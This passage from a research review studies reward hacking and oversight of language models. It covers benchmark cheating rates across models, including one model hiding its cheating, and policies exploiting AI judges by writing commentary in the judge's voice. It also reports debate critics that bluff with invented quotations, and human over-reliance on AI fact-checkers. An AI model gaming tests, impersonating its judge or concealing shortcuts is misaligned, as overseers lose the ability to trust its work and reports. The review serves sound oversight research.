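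The success rate was also a poor predictor of the exploit rate across all 13 models, with a rank correlation of only 0.06. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but Opus 4.5 took no logged shortcuts and o3 took them 11.8% of the time.

Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks that kept the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and every model cheated more. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the small rise for Opus 4.5 could be chance. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in training between models cannot explain the increase.

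A toy model shows how these influences fit together. Suppose a model first tries to do the task honestly and succeeds with probability h. If it fails, it finds a flaw in the check with probability f, and it exploits a flaw it has found with probability w. Then

exploitation = (1 − h) × f × w.

Greater capability raises both h and f, which pull in opposite directions. The inclination to cheat, w, depends more on training. With invented numbers and w fixed at 0.5:

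| Model | Honest success (h) | Finds the flaw (f) | Exploitation | Exploitation if the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7% | 10% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5% | 45% |

As capability increases, exploitation rises and then falls on the ordinary task, but only rises on the impossible task because h is zero there. Training that doubled w would double every percentage in the table.

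Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran a real version of the impossible task in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered software tests to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. As the toy model predicts, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks.

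But the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A greater ability to find flaws cannot explain that, so a change in the models' inclination to cheat is the more likely cause. That inclination also depends heavily on how the request is worded. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% with the strictest wording, an instruction to stop and report faulty tests.

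In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, found that models knew their cheating was not what users wanted and disavowed it when asked. This supports treating inclination separately.

The toy model leaves out cases where a model cheats even though it could have done the work. In one of Thaman's examples, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and finished in two tool calls instead of the roughly eight that the honest route takes. An agent that looks for the quickest route may keep cheating however capable it becomes.

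### Trends across released models

Rates from different tests are not comparable, but a few evaluators have run the same test on successive models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible coding problems. The other rows in the table below come from Thaman's benchmark.

| Models, oldest first | Exploitation | Success on the same benchmark |
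|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 0.9%, 6.8%, 11.8% | 79.5%, 86.7%, 87.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6%, 3.9%, 0.0% | 82.0%, 84.0%, 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 45.0%, 37.5% | not applicable |
| The same two, told not to hack | 37.5%, 20.0% | not applicable |

Success rose steadily in both of Thaman's model series. Exploitation rose with it in the OpenAI models, but in the Anthropic models it rose and then fell to zero. Someone who looked only at the OpenAI models, or only at the first two Claude models, would probably have concluded that greater capability causes more exploitation.

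Later results are just as mixed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other publicly available model it had tested. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so much that its estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. By contrast, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one set of hacking tests on many models and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat, but found no clear trend as capability increased.

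Sycophancy has not followed capability closely either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user leaned towards one side of a decision. An AI rater then counted the arguments for and against that side in the models' replies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The imbalance was somewhat smaller in the earliest models, but it has shown no significant trend since 2024, though models have become far more capable in that time.

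None of these series isolates the effect of capability, because successive models differ in size, pretraining data and the amount of reinforcement learning, and developers train against known kinds of cheating. Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point about comparing rates between models. Anthropic may have made Mythos Preview less inclined to cheat than Opus 4.6 but better at finding flaws, in which case the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% would reflect both changes.

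The rates also cover only the cheating that evaluators detect. Thaman calls his figures lower bounds, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety research group MIRI, collects reports of exploits that are more complex and take more steps. If newer exploits are harder to spot, the measured rate could stay flat or fall while actual cheating rises.

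Pan and colleagues largely avoided differences in training by treating small agents of every size the same way, as did the experiments that varied policy size against an AI judge. Companies have little reason to release a family of models trained this way and without training against cheating, so the evidence from released models will probably stay ambiguous.

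## Does helping the rater reduce exploitation?

In the most direct test so far, giving an AI judge a critic slowed exploitation considerably, but only on competition mathematics and only while the critic had to keep its objections short. More studies show that help can make raters more accurate on a fixed set of answers. This is weaker evidence for the optimists' view, because a policy trained against an assisted rater may learn to fool both the rater and the helper.

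### The assumption behind code critics

The OpenAI critic project that Leike described was an early attempt to help raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared AI critics with reviewers from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, spent around 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Even so, the specially trained critic and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs planted in the programs than the reviewers. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, people preferred the AI's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

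The critics also flagged nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from a critic's draft deleted some of these complaints. Their reviews were far more thorough than those of reviewers working alone. Compared with the critic's own reviews, they were not more thorough but contained fewer invented bugs, so the people mainly helped by removing bad complaints. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that assisted reviewers outperformed unassisted ones 60% of the time, and that the company was starting to bring such critics into its RLHF rating process.

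The critic also found problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged one of these answers, a second rater who read the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two percentages are not quite comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

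All these results concern reviews and ratings. McAleese and colleagues wrote that an ideal test would train one policy with assisted raters and another with unassisted raters, then compare the policies' code. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also noted that this might not hold, because critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones that a policy could exploit.

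### A critic trained alongside the policy

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues made the comparison with an AI judge in place of people. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed during training. The problems resembled those in the AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. The researchers had an answer key, but in the runs with a judge they used it only to measure accuracy.

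In the baseline runs, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. In the debate runs, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote an objection before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25, so each could gain only if the other lost. Both could reason at length in private, but the judge saw only the finished solution and the objection. A third kind of run rewarded the policy for matching the answer key.

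| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed nearly half of the distance between the judge and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

That percentage is uncertain because the answer-key result comes from a single run. The critic would have recovered 57% of the gap if the true value of that result were one point lower, and 37% if it were one point higher. The evidence that debate had the higher peak is stronger because it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was higher at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

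More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training when the judge had a critic, although it rose more slowly. Under the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept climbing. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key also held up for much longer with a critic. On most tasks that need an AI judge, developers have no answer key for deciding when to stop training, so they would benefit from a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

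Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the contest stable, the researchers cut the learning rate in the debate runs to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. They compared the runs by training step, so at any given step the debate solver had probably been optimized much less. But slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak, and matches between earlier and later versions of the two players suggest that both had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. Still, a comparison at equal KL, or with a baseline trained at the same slow rate, would show how much of the protection came from the critic.

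### What the policy learned without a critic

The baseline policy exploited the judge mainly by adding commentary to its solutions that declared them correct. It wrote this commentary in the voice of the judge or of a critic, though those runs had no critic. About 90% of solutions included it by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

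A trick like this is easier to learn than mathematics because it works on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the policy rewarded by the answer key overfitted badly, doing much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. The policy rewarded by the judge had a much smaller gap. The researchers suggest that an AI judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

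Under debate, the solver did not start impersonating the judge, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. This is encouraging, but a developer could probably catch impersonation with a simple filter, and the study doesn't show how much of the critic's advantage would remain if the baseline had one.

Two simpler remedies made things worse. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking about one solution at a time. This is discouraging for RLHF, which usually uses pairwise comparisons. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the policy then deteriorated faster than the baseline.

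Kenton and colleagues report that every policy they trained directly on an AI judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training process prevents it. They therefore agree with much of the pessimists' case about a fixed rater. Like Leike, they place their hopes in a helper that improves along with the policy, which theirs does because the two are the same model.

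### A weaker judge and a second reply

To see whether help could make up for a less capable judge, the researchers repeated the experiment with the weakened judge described earlier. They also added a longer debate in which the solver wrote a rebuttal to the critic before the judge voted.

The solver exploited the weakened judge fastest when the judge worked alone. A critic helped keep the judge's verdicts reliable and the solver accurate, and a critic followed by a rebuttal helped more. Training with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critic alone. Preliminary experiments found no benefit from adding the rebuttal with the normal judge, since its verdicts were already reliable.

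This is the most direct evidence that assistance can offset a rater's weakness during training. But the study used only one starting policy, so estimating the assisted slope would require repeating it with several.

The debates were less reassuring than the scores. The critic mostly bluffed when the judge was weakened. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The solver's rebuttal also used capitals and accusations. When the critic made a valid point, it was nearly always about a copying mistake.

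### Critics that exploit the judge

The main debate runs worked only because the researchers limited the critic's objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the objections grew much longer, the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces exploitation by the critic by default. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

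Asking the critic to be honest made no difference. Its default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic the researchers had told to attack. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

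The reward also overrode the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers. The solver obeyed them at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Instructions in a prompt are easy to train away, so this result is weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

A dishonest critic does not necessarily ruin the solver, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. The solver's training depends on whether the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones after hearing the critic. Suppose that a judge working alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and that a dishonest critic reduces these figures to 40% and 5%. If half the solutions are correct,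 the critic has exploited the judge enough to lower its accuracy from 80% to 67.5%. Yet the solver has less opportunity to exploit the judge, because a correct solution is now eight times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, up from three times.

Something like this seems to have happened in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. That experiment also trained a solver and a critic against a weaker judge on mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable during training. The solver's accuracy rose anyway. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model being trained, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate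 protects the judge, but both showed that debate can improve the solver.

The judge may also be hard to help even when the critic can tell whether a solution is correct. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for accurately stating whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change, problems that a better critic would not fix.

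### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, studied this without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 texts in all. The group then calculated how accurate the solver would be if it picked solutions to win the judge's approval, and how that accuracy would change if the critic picked its most damaging critiques.

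On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest without a critique raised approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge one critique of each solution removed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles. On formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, the rebuttal raised approval but lowered accuracy.

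In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. If so, assistance is more complicated and less safe than it would be with an ordinary critique, because developers have to train a critic that might learn to exploit the judge.

The results may differ because a policy in training can discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, while picking the best of several solutions to one question cannot. The policy can also learn what a frozen critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment lists this difference between selection and training as a limitation of its method. Its main analysis also covers only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic.

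### When a critic improves a judge's verdicts

A critic helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can use that knowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids. One model wrote an answer, a second copy of that model acted as the critic and chose whether to argue for or against the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model defend its answer without a critic. No model was trained on the judge's verdicts.

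The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. These figures come from a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the problem itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gap in solve rates | Change in balanced accuracy | Judge did its own checking |
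|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 8.5 points | +14.3 points | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 8.7 points | +1.1 points | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 13.2 points | −0.7 points | 67% → 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 points | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 31.7 points | +13.1 points | 100% → 100% |

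The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims without testing them.

The capability gap did not predict where the critic helped. The critic helped in only one of two programming pairings with almost the same gap in solve rates, but it helped in both pairings with the widest gaps. This is encouraging, because a judge that could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles still benefited from a critic that could solve 62.5%. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt for the judge roughly halved the measured gain for the larger Qwen pairing.

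In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on mathematics. The critic helped in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight. One of the two was the gpt-oss pairing, which had shown no clear benefit on programming, so a critic that helps a judge on one subject may not help the same judge on another. Rebuttals added nothing in either round of experiments, but a rebuttal did help the weakened judge in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues.

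The follow-up also casts doubt on how much the judges were checking. On programming, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic much of the time.

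When a judge adopts the critic's verdict, the critic is in effect doing the rating. This closes the capability gap between rater and policy if the critic is as capable as the policy and tries to be accurate. But if training rewards the critic for winning, the judge's trust becomes another weakness the critic can exploit. The critics in these tests were not rewarded for winning, so the results do not show which effect would be stronger.

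### People who trust the assistant too much

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly. Combining the two raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could also see evidence the AI had collected.

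The combination relied on the AI's confidence. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it reached its most common verdict. If that share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of several people in place of the AI's. This happened for 280 sentences, of which the AI had judged 60.5% correctly and the people 71.3%. The improvement over the whole set is therefore

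280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people saw the evidence, their majority verdicts on the same sentences were 84.5% accurate, which raises the total gain to about 3.5 points.

Not all of that extra gain came from the evidence, because many of the assisted raters had practised in earlier rounds. One round allowed a fairer comparison because separate groups of raters saw different kinds of help at the same time. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had misjudged, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

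Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict had a larger effect in both directions. Raters' accuracy rose to 84–86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help. This is over-reliance, or trusting an assistant when one would have done better alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. A version that showed arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not help either, possibly because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

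In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved with practice and judged 82.7% of sentences correctly without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Combining people with the AI still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy, so the people remained useful.

Later work suggests that fact-checking was a favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have reached only 77.8%. The AI's confidence was a poor predictor of when people were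 right and it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was correct and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to accept correct suggestions and showed little sign of learning to reject wrong ones. Breaking a question into smaller parts helped with long documents and factual searches but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

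The result was more favourable in legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with the help of an AI that recommended a verdict on each. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than the mistakes they missed hurt them.

None of these studies trained a policy on the assisted verdicts, and over-reliance could do more harm if someone did. Suppose that a rater is right 75% of the time alone. With an assistant, the rater is right 90% of the time when the assistant is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the assistant is right about 85% of a fixed set of answers, the assisted rater scores

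0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% = 84%,

a clear improvement. Training then rewards the policy for answers that get past both of them, and those are more often answers about which the assistant is wrong. If the assistant becomes right only half the time, the assisted rater's accuracy falls to 70%. Should the unaided rater still manage 75% on the new answers, the assistant has become a liability, and with these numbers that happens once it is right less than 62.5% of the time. Showing evidence without a verdict would lower this risk, but a policy could also learn to make claims for which misleading evidence is easy to find.

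## Why are clean measurements hard to get?

An ideal experiment would widen the capability gap between model and rater, change nothing else, and count every wrong answer the rater accepted. In practice, researchers face three problems, each with a partial remedy. They often don't know which answers are wrong, and they can't widen the gap without changing the models in other ways. Even with a correct count, the failure rate can rise or fall as the gap widens, depending on what they divide the count by.

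### Missing answer keys

Developers use raters when they have no correct answers to train on, but researchers need correct answers to tell whether the raters were fooled. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a task had such answers, developers would train on them directly and would not need raters. So most experiments use mathematics or code as a stand-in for tasks like summarizing long documents or weighing competing values.

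The stand-ins differ from the real tasks in ways that could bias the results in either direction. When an answer key is used, a solution with the right final answer counts as correct even if its reasoning is bad. A judge who finds a faulty step therefore can't reject the solution for that alone, and may have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. This makes checking harder than on a task where one flaw is enough to reject a solution. But Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to see through plausible or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer.

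For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, researchers usually substitute a stronger model or a panel of models, but these may share the judge's blind spots. Zhou gave judges from three model families, one of which had supplied the training signal, a trained policy's wrong answers to problems that did have a key. Of roughly 1,050 wrong answers, 581 were accepted by all three judges, compared with about 497 if their mistakes had been independent. Without the key, a researcher who treated unanimous approval as the gold label would have recorded all 581 as correct.

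Even a key needs a program to compare answers with it, and that program's mistakes can create a trend that isn't there. Suppose it marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, perhaps because of their formatting. The judge accepts all of those, along with 20% of the answers that really are wrong. For 1,000 answers from each of two policies, this gives:

| | Weaker policy, 40% right | Stronger policy, 95% right |
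|---|---|---|
| Answers that really are wrong | 600 | 50 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 8 | 19 |
| "Wrong" answers the judge accepts | 128 | 29 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 21% | 42% |

The judge is equally reliable in both columns, but the stronger policy seems to fool it twice as often. Real checking programs make this kind of mistake. Wang examined 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them, 12 of which came from the larger policy paired with the best judge. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and disagreed with their program on five, all correct answers that were not in the expected format.

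Reading a sample of the accepted "wrong" answers corrects most of this error on school mathematics. This check is more difficult on harder problems, because the reader also has to know the right answer.

### Exploits that fool the experimenter

Doomimir, the pessimist in Davis's dialogue, has a more basic objection. Training on approval produces answers that look good to people, including the people who run experiments. If an exploit fools both them and the raters, nobody records a failure. The policy might repeat a falsehood that even experts believe, or recommend a product whose harm, like that of leaded petrol, takes decades to appear. On this view, a low measured rate of exploitation is weak evidence of safety, because researchers would see a low rate whether exploitation was rare or very skilful.

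Researchers don't have to see through an argument if they can look up the answer. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, invented statistics persuaded people, but the researchers still caught them with the answer key. Later outcomes can also serve as an answer key. For example, researchers could train a policy on people's ratings of its forecasts, then score the forecasts once the events have happened.

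Both methods catch only errors that someone can eventually check, and outcomes have to arrive before the study ends. Applying the results to other questions requires assuming that the policy behaves similarly on them. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia says that any mismatch between how a model looks and what it does must show up in its behavior under some conditions. Her example is a video-game agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this.

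Doomimir asks whether she could have named that failure in advance. The challenge is fair, because moving the coin is an obvious test only to someone who already suspects that the agent is ignoring it. Answer keys help because, unlike detectors for known tricks, they catch wrong answers of every kind, including kinds nobody thought to look for.

### Changing the gap changes other things

Researchers usually widen the gap between model and rater by swapping one model for another, which also changes the style and format of the answers and the kinds of mistakes in them. Sometimes the gap also appears to change when the model's ability has barely changed. After 50 training steps against a 3B judge, the accuracy of Wang's smaller policy rose by 13 percentage points when it sampled answers at random, as in training, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most probable next word. Training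 had mostly made its random samples resemble the answers it already favoured. Reporting accuracy both ways prevents this confusion.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

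similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 94% of the questions, their similarity is (94 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or about 0.68. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

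Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a 72B Qwen judge marked 71% of a 7B Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a 70B Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the Qwen model.

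In a comparison of 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, the more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, even among models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Mistakes shared by the policy and the judge complicate experiments on the gap in ability between them. If a researcher enlarges both models together, the gap may stay the same while their shared mistakes increase, so exploitation could rise for reasons unrelated to the gap. Replacing the judge with one from another model family changes both the judge's ability and how many mistakes it shares with the policy.

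A sensible precaution is to measure how similar each policy is to its judge before training, and to compare pairs that are equally similar. But Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and models may share habits in long answers that such questions don't reveal. Their results are also correlational. Showing that similarity causes lenient judging would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

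### Artificially weak raters

A convenient way to weaken a rater is to take something away, such as time or the chance to reason, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge. But a rater weakened this way still has the knowledge to do better, which a rater who is out of their depth lacks.

Zhou's judge accepted almost no wrong answers once it had to write its own answer first, but only because it could already solve most of the problems. Researchers who studied only handicapped judges like this one might conclude that oversight of stronger models is easy to repair.

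The mistake can also go the other way. A policy trained against a hurried expert might learn to write more than the expert has time to read, but that tactic does not work on every rater with less knowledge than the policy.

Researchers can test whether a handicap mimics ignorance by finding a handicapped rater and a less knowledgeable one that are equally accurate before training, then training a policy against each. If both policies learn to exploit their raters in the same ways, the handicap is a reasonable substitute. If they don't, experiments with handicapped raters may be misleading. Using a small model as the less knowledgeable rater complicates the comparison, because small models also follow instructions less reliably, and a policy may exploit faults that no human novice has. Researchers also can't repeat these experiments with today's experts in the novices' place, because nobody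 is far enough ahead of those experts to check the results.

### Unequal optimization pressure

A stronger policy may learn more from each training step, so two policies at the same step may have been under quite different amounts of pressure. The usual correction is to compare them at the same KL. In Wang's experiment, whether the larger policy exploited its judge sooner, later or at about the same time depended on the judge and the threshold. Against the 7B Qwen judge, the larger policy led only at a fooled fraction of 0.5, and at 0.3 there was no clear difference in steps or KL. Against the 3B Qwen judge, it took about 30% more steps to reach 0.3.

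KL is also flawed, because it counts every change in a policy's behavior, including harmless ones. Under one of Wang's judges, the policies began to introduce their final answers with a different phrase. If the starting model uses a phrase in 1% of its answers and the trained policy uses it in all of them, that alone adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL. By comparison, the smaller policy's total KL was only 5.0 to 7.3 when its fooled fraction against the 3B judge reached 0.3.

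The training method can also push a weaker policy harder towards the same trick. Lyu and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the policy writes several answers to each question (eight in their runs) and training favours those that score above the group's average. The strength of the push towards an accepted answer is

push = √(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of the eight answers that the judge accepts. Suppose that one answer uses a trick and the judge accepts it. If the other seven are honest failures that the judge rejects, the push towards the trick is about 2.5. If five of the others are correct and the judge accepts them too, the push is only about 0.5.

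A stronger policy solves more of the same questions, so training on them reinforces the trick less. Lyu and colleagues found that training reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on their hard questions as on their easy ones, which helps explain why only the hard ones led to exploitation. A stronger policy may therefore look safer until developers give it harder questions.

Researchers could instead compare policies after equal numbers of rewarded exploits. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold after the judge had rewarded it 234 to 804 times, a fairly narrow range given how much else varied. But this comparison works only for exploits that researchers can recognize and count.

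### Opposite trends from the same runs

A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, so it matters whether researchers count exploitation per answer or per wrong answer. Suppose two policies train against the same rater, and each answers the same 1,000 questions before and after training. Suppose also that training changes neither policy's accuracy, and that the weaker policy misses every question the stronger one misses.

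| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 180 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 360 | 150 |
| Rise per 100 answers | 18 | 9 |
| Rise per 100 wrong answers | 30 | 45 |

Counted per answer, exploitation halves as the policy gets stronger. Counted per wrong answer, it rises by half.

Suppose that, on the 200 questions both policies miss, the rater accepted 60 of the weaker policy's answers before training and 150 afterwards, the same as for the stronger policy. The rise is then 45 per 100 for both, so there is no trend. The stronger policy's overall rate per wrong answer was higher only because it no longer missed the 400 easier questions, where training had increased the rater's acceptance of wrong answers by less.

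Someone who uses the model needs the rate per answer, which is how often an answer will be wrong but convincing. A developer who relies on raters to catch mistakes needs the rate per wrong answer, which is how often a wrong answer will be convincing. The best test of whether a more capable policy writes more convincing mistakes is to compare the policies on questions that both miss, but there may be few of these questions, and they are unusually hard.

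Something similar happened in Wang's experiment with the 7B Qwen judge. Late in training, the judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger policy's. But on the held-out problems, the smaller policy was wrong 67% of the time and the larger one 39%. Multiplying these rates gives about 31 accepted mistakes per 100 answers for the smaller policy and 21 for the larger. These estimates are rough, because the acceptance rates and error rates come from different problems. The gap between 47% and 54% is also doubtful, because it disappeared after Wang corrected the errors in the answer checker.

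### Floors and ceilings

The difference between approval and accuracy has a built-in ceiling. Zhou breaks it down as

approval − accuracy = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share right × false-rejection rate),

so it can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that is right 90% of the time can't show a difference of more than 10 points, even if the rater accepts all its mistakes. When Zhou let a 4B model reason before answering, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the difference after training was only 8.6 points. Yet the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers.

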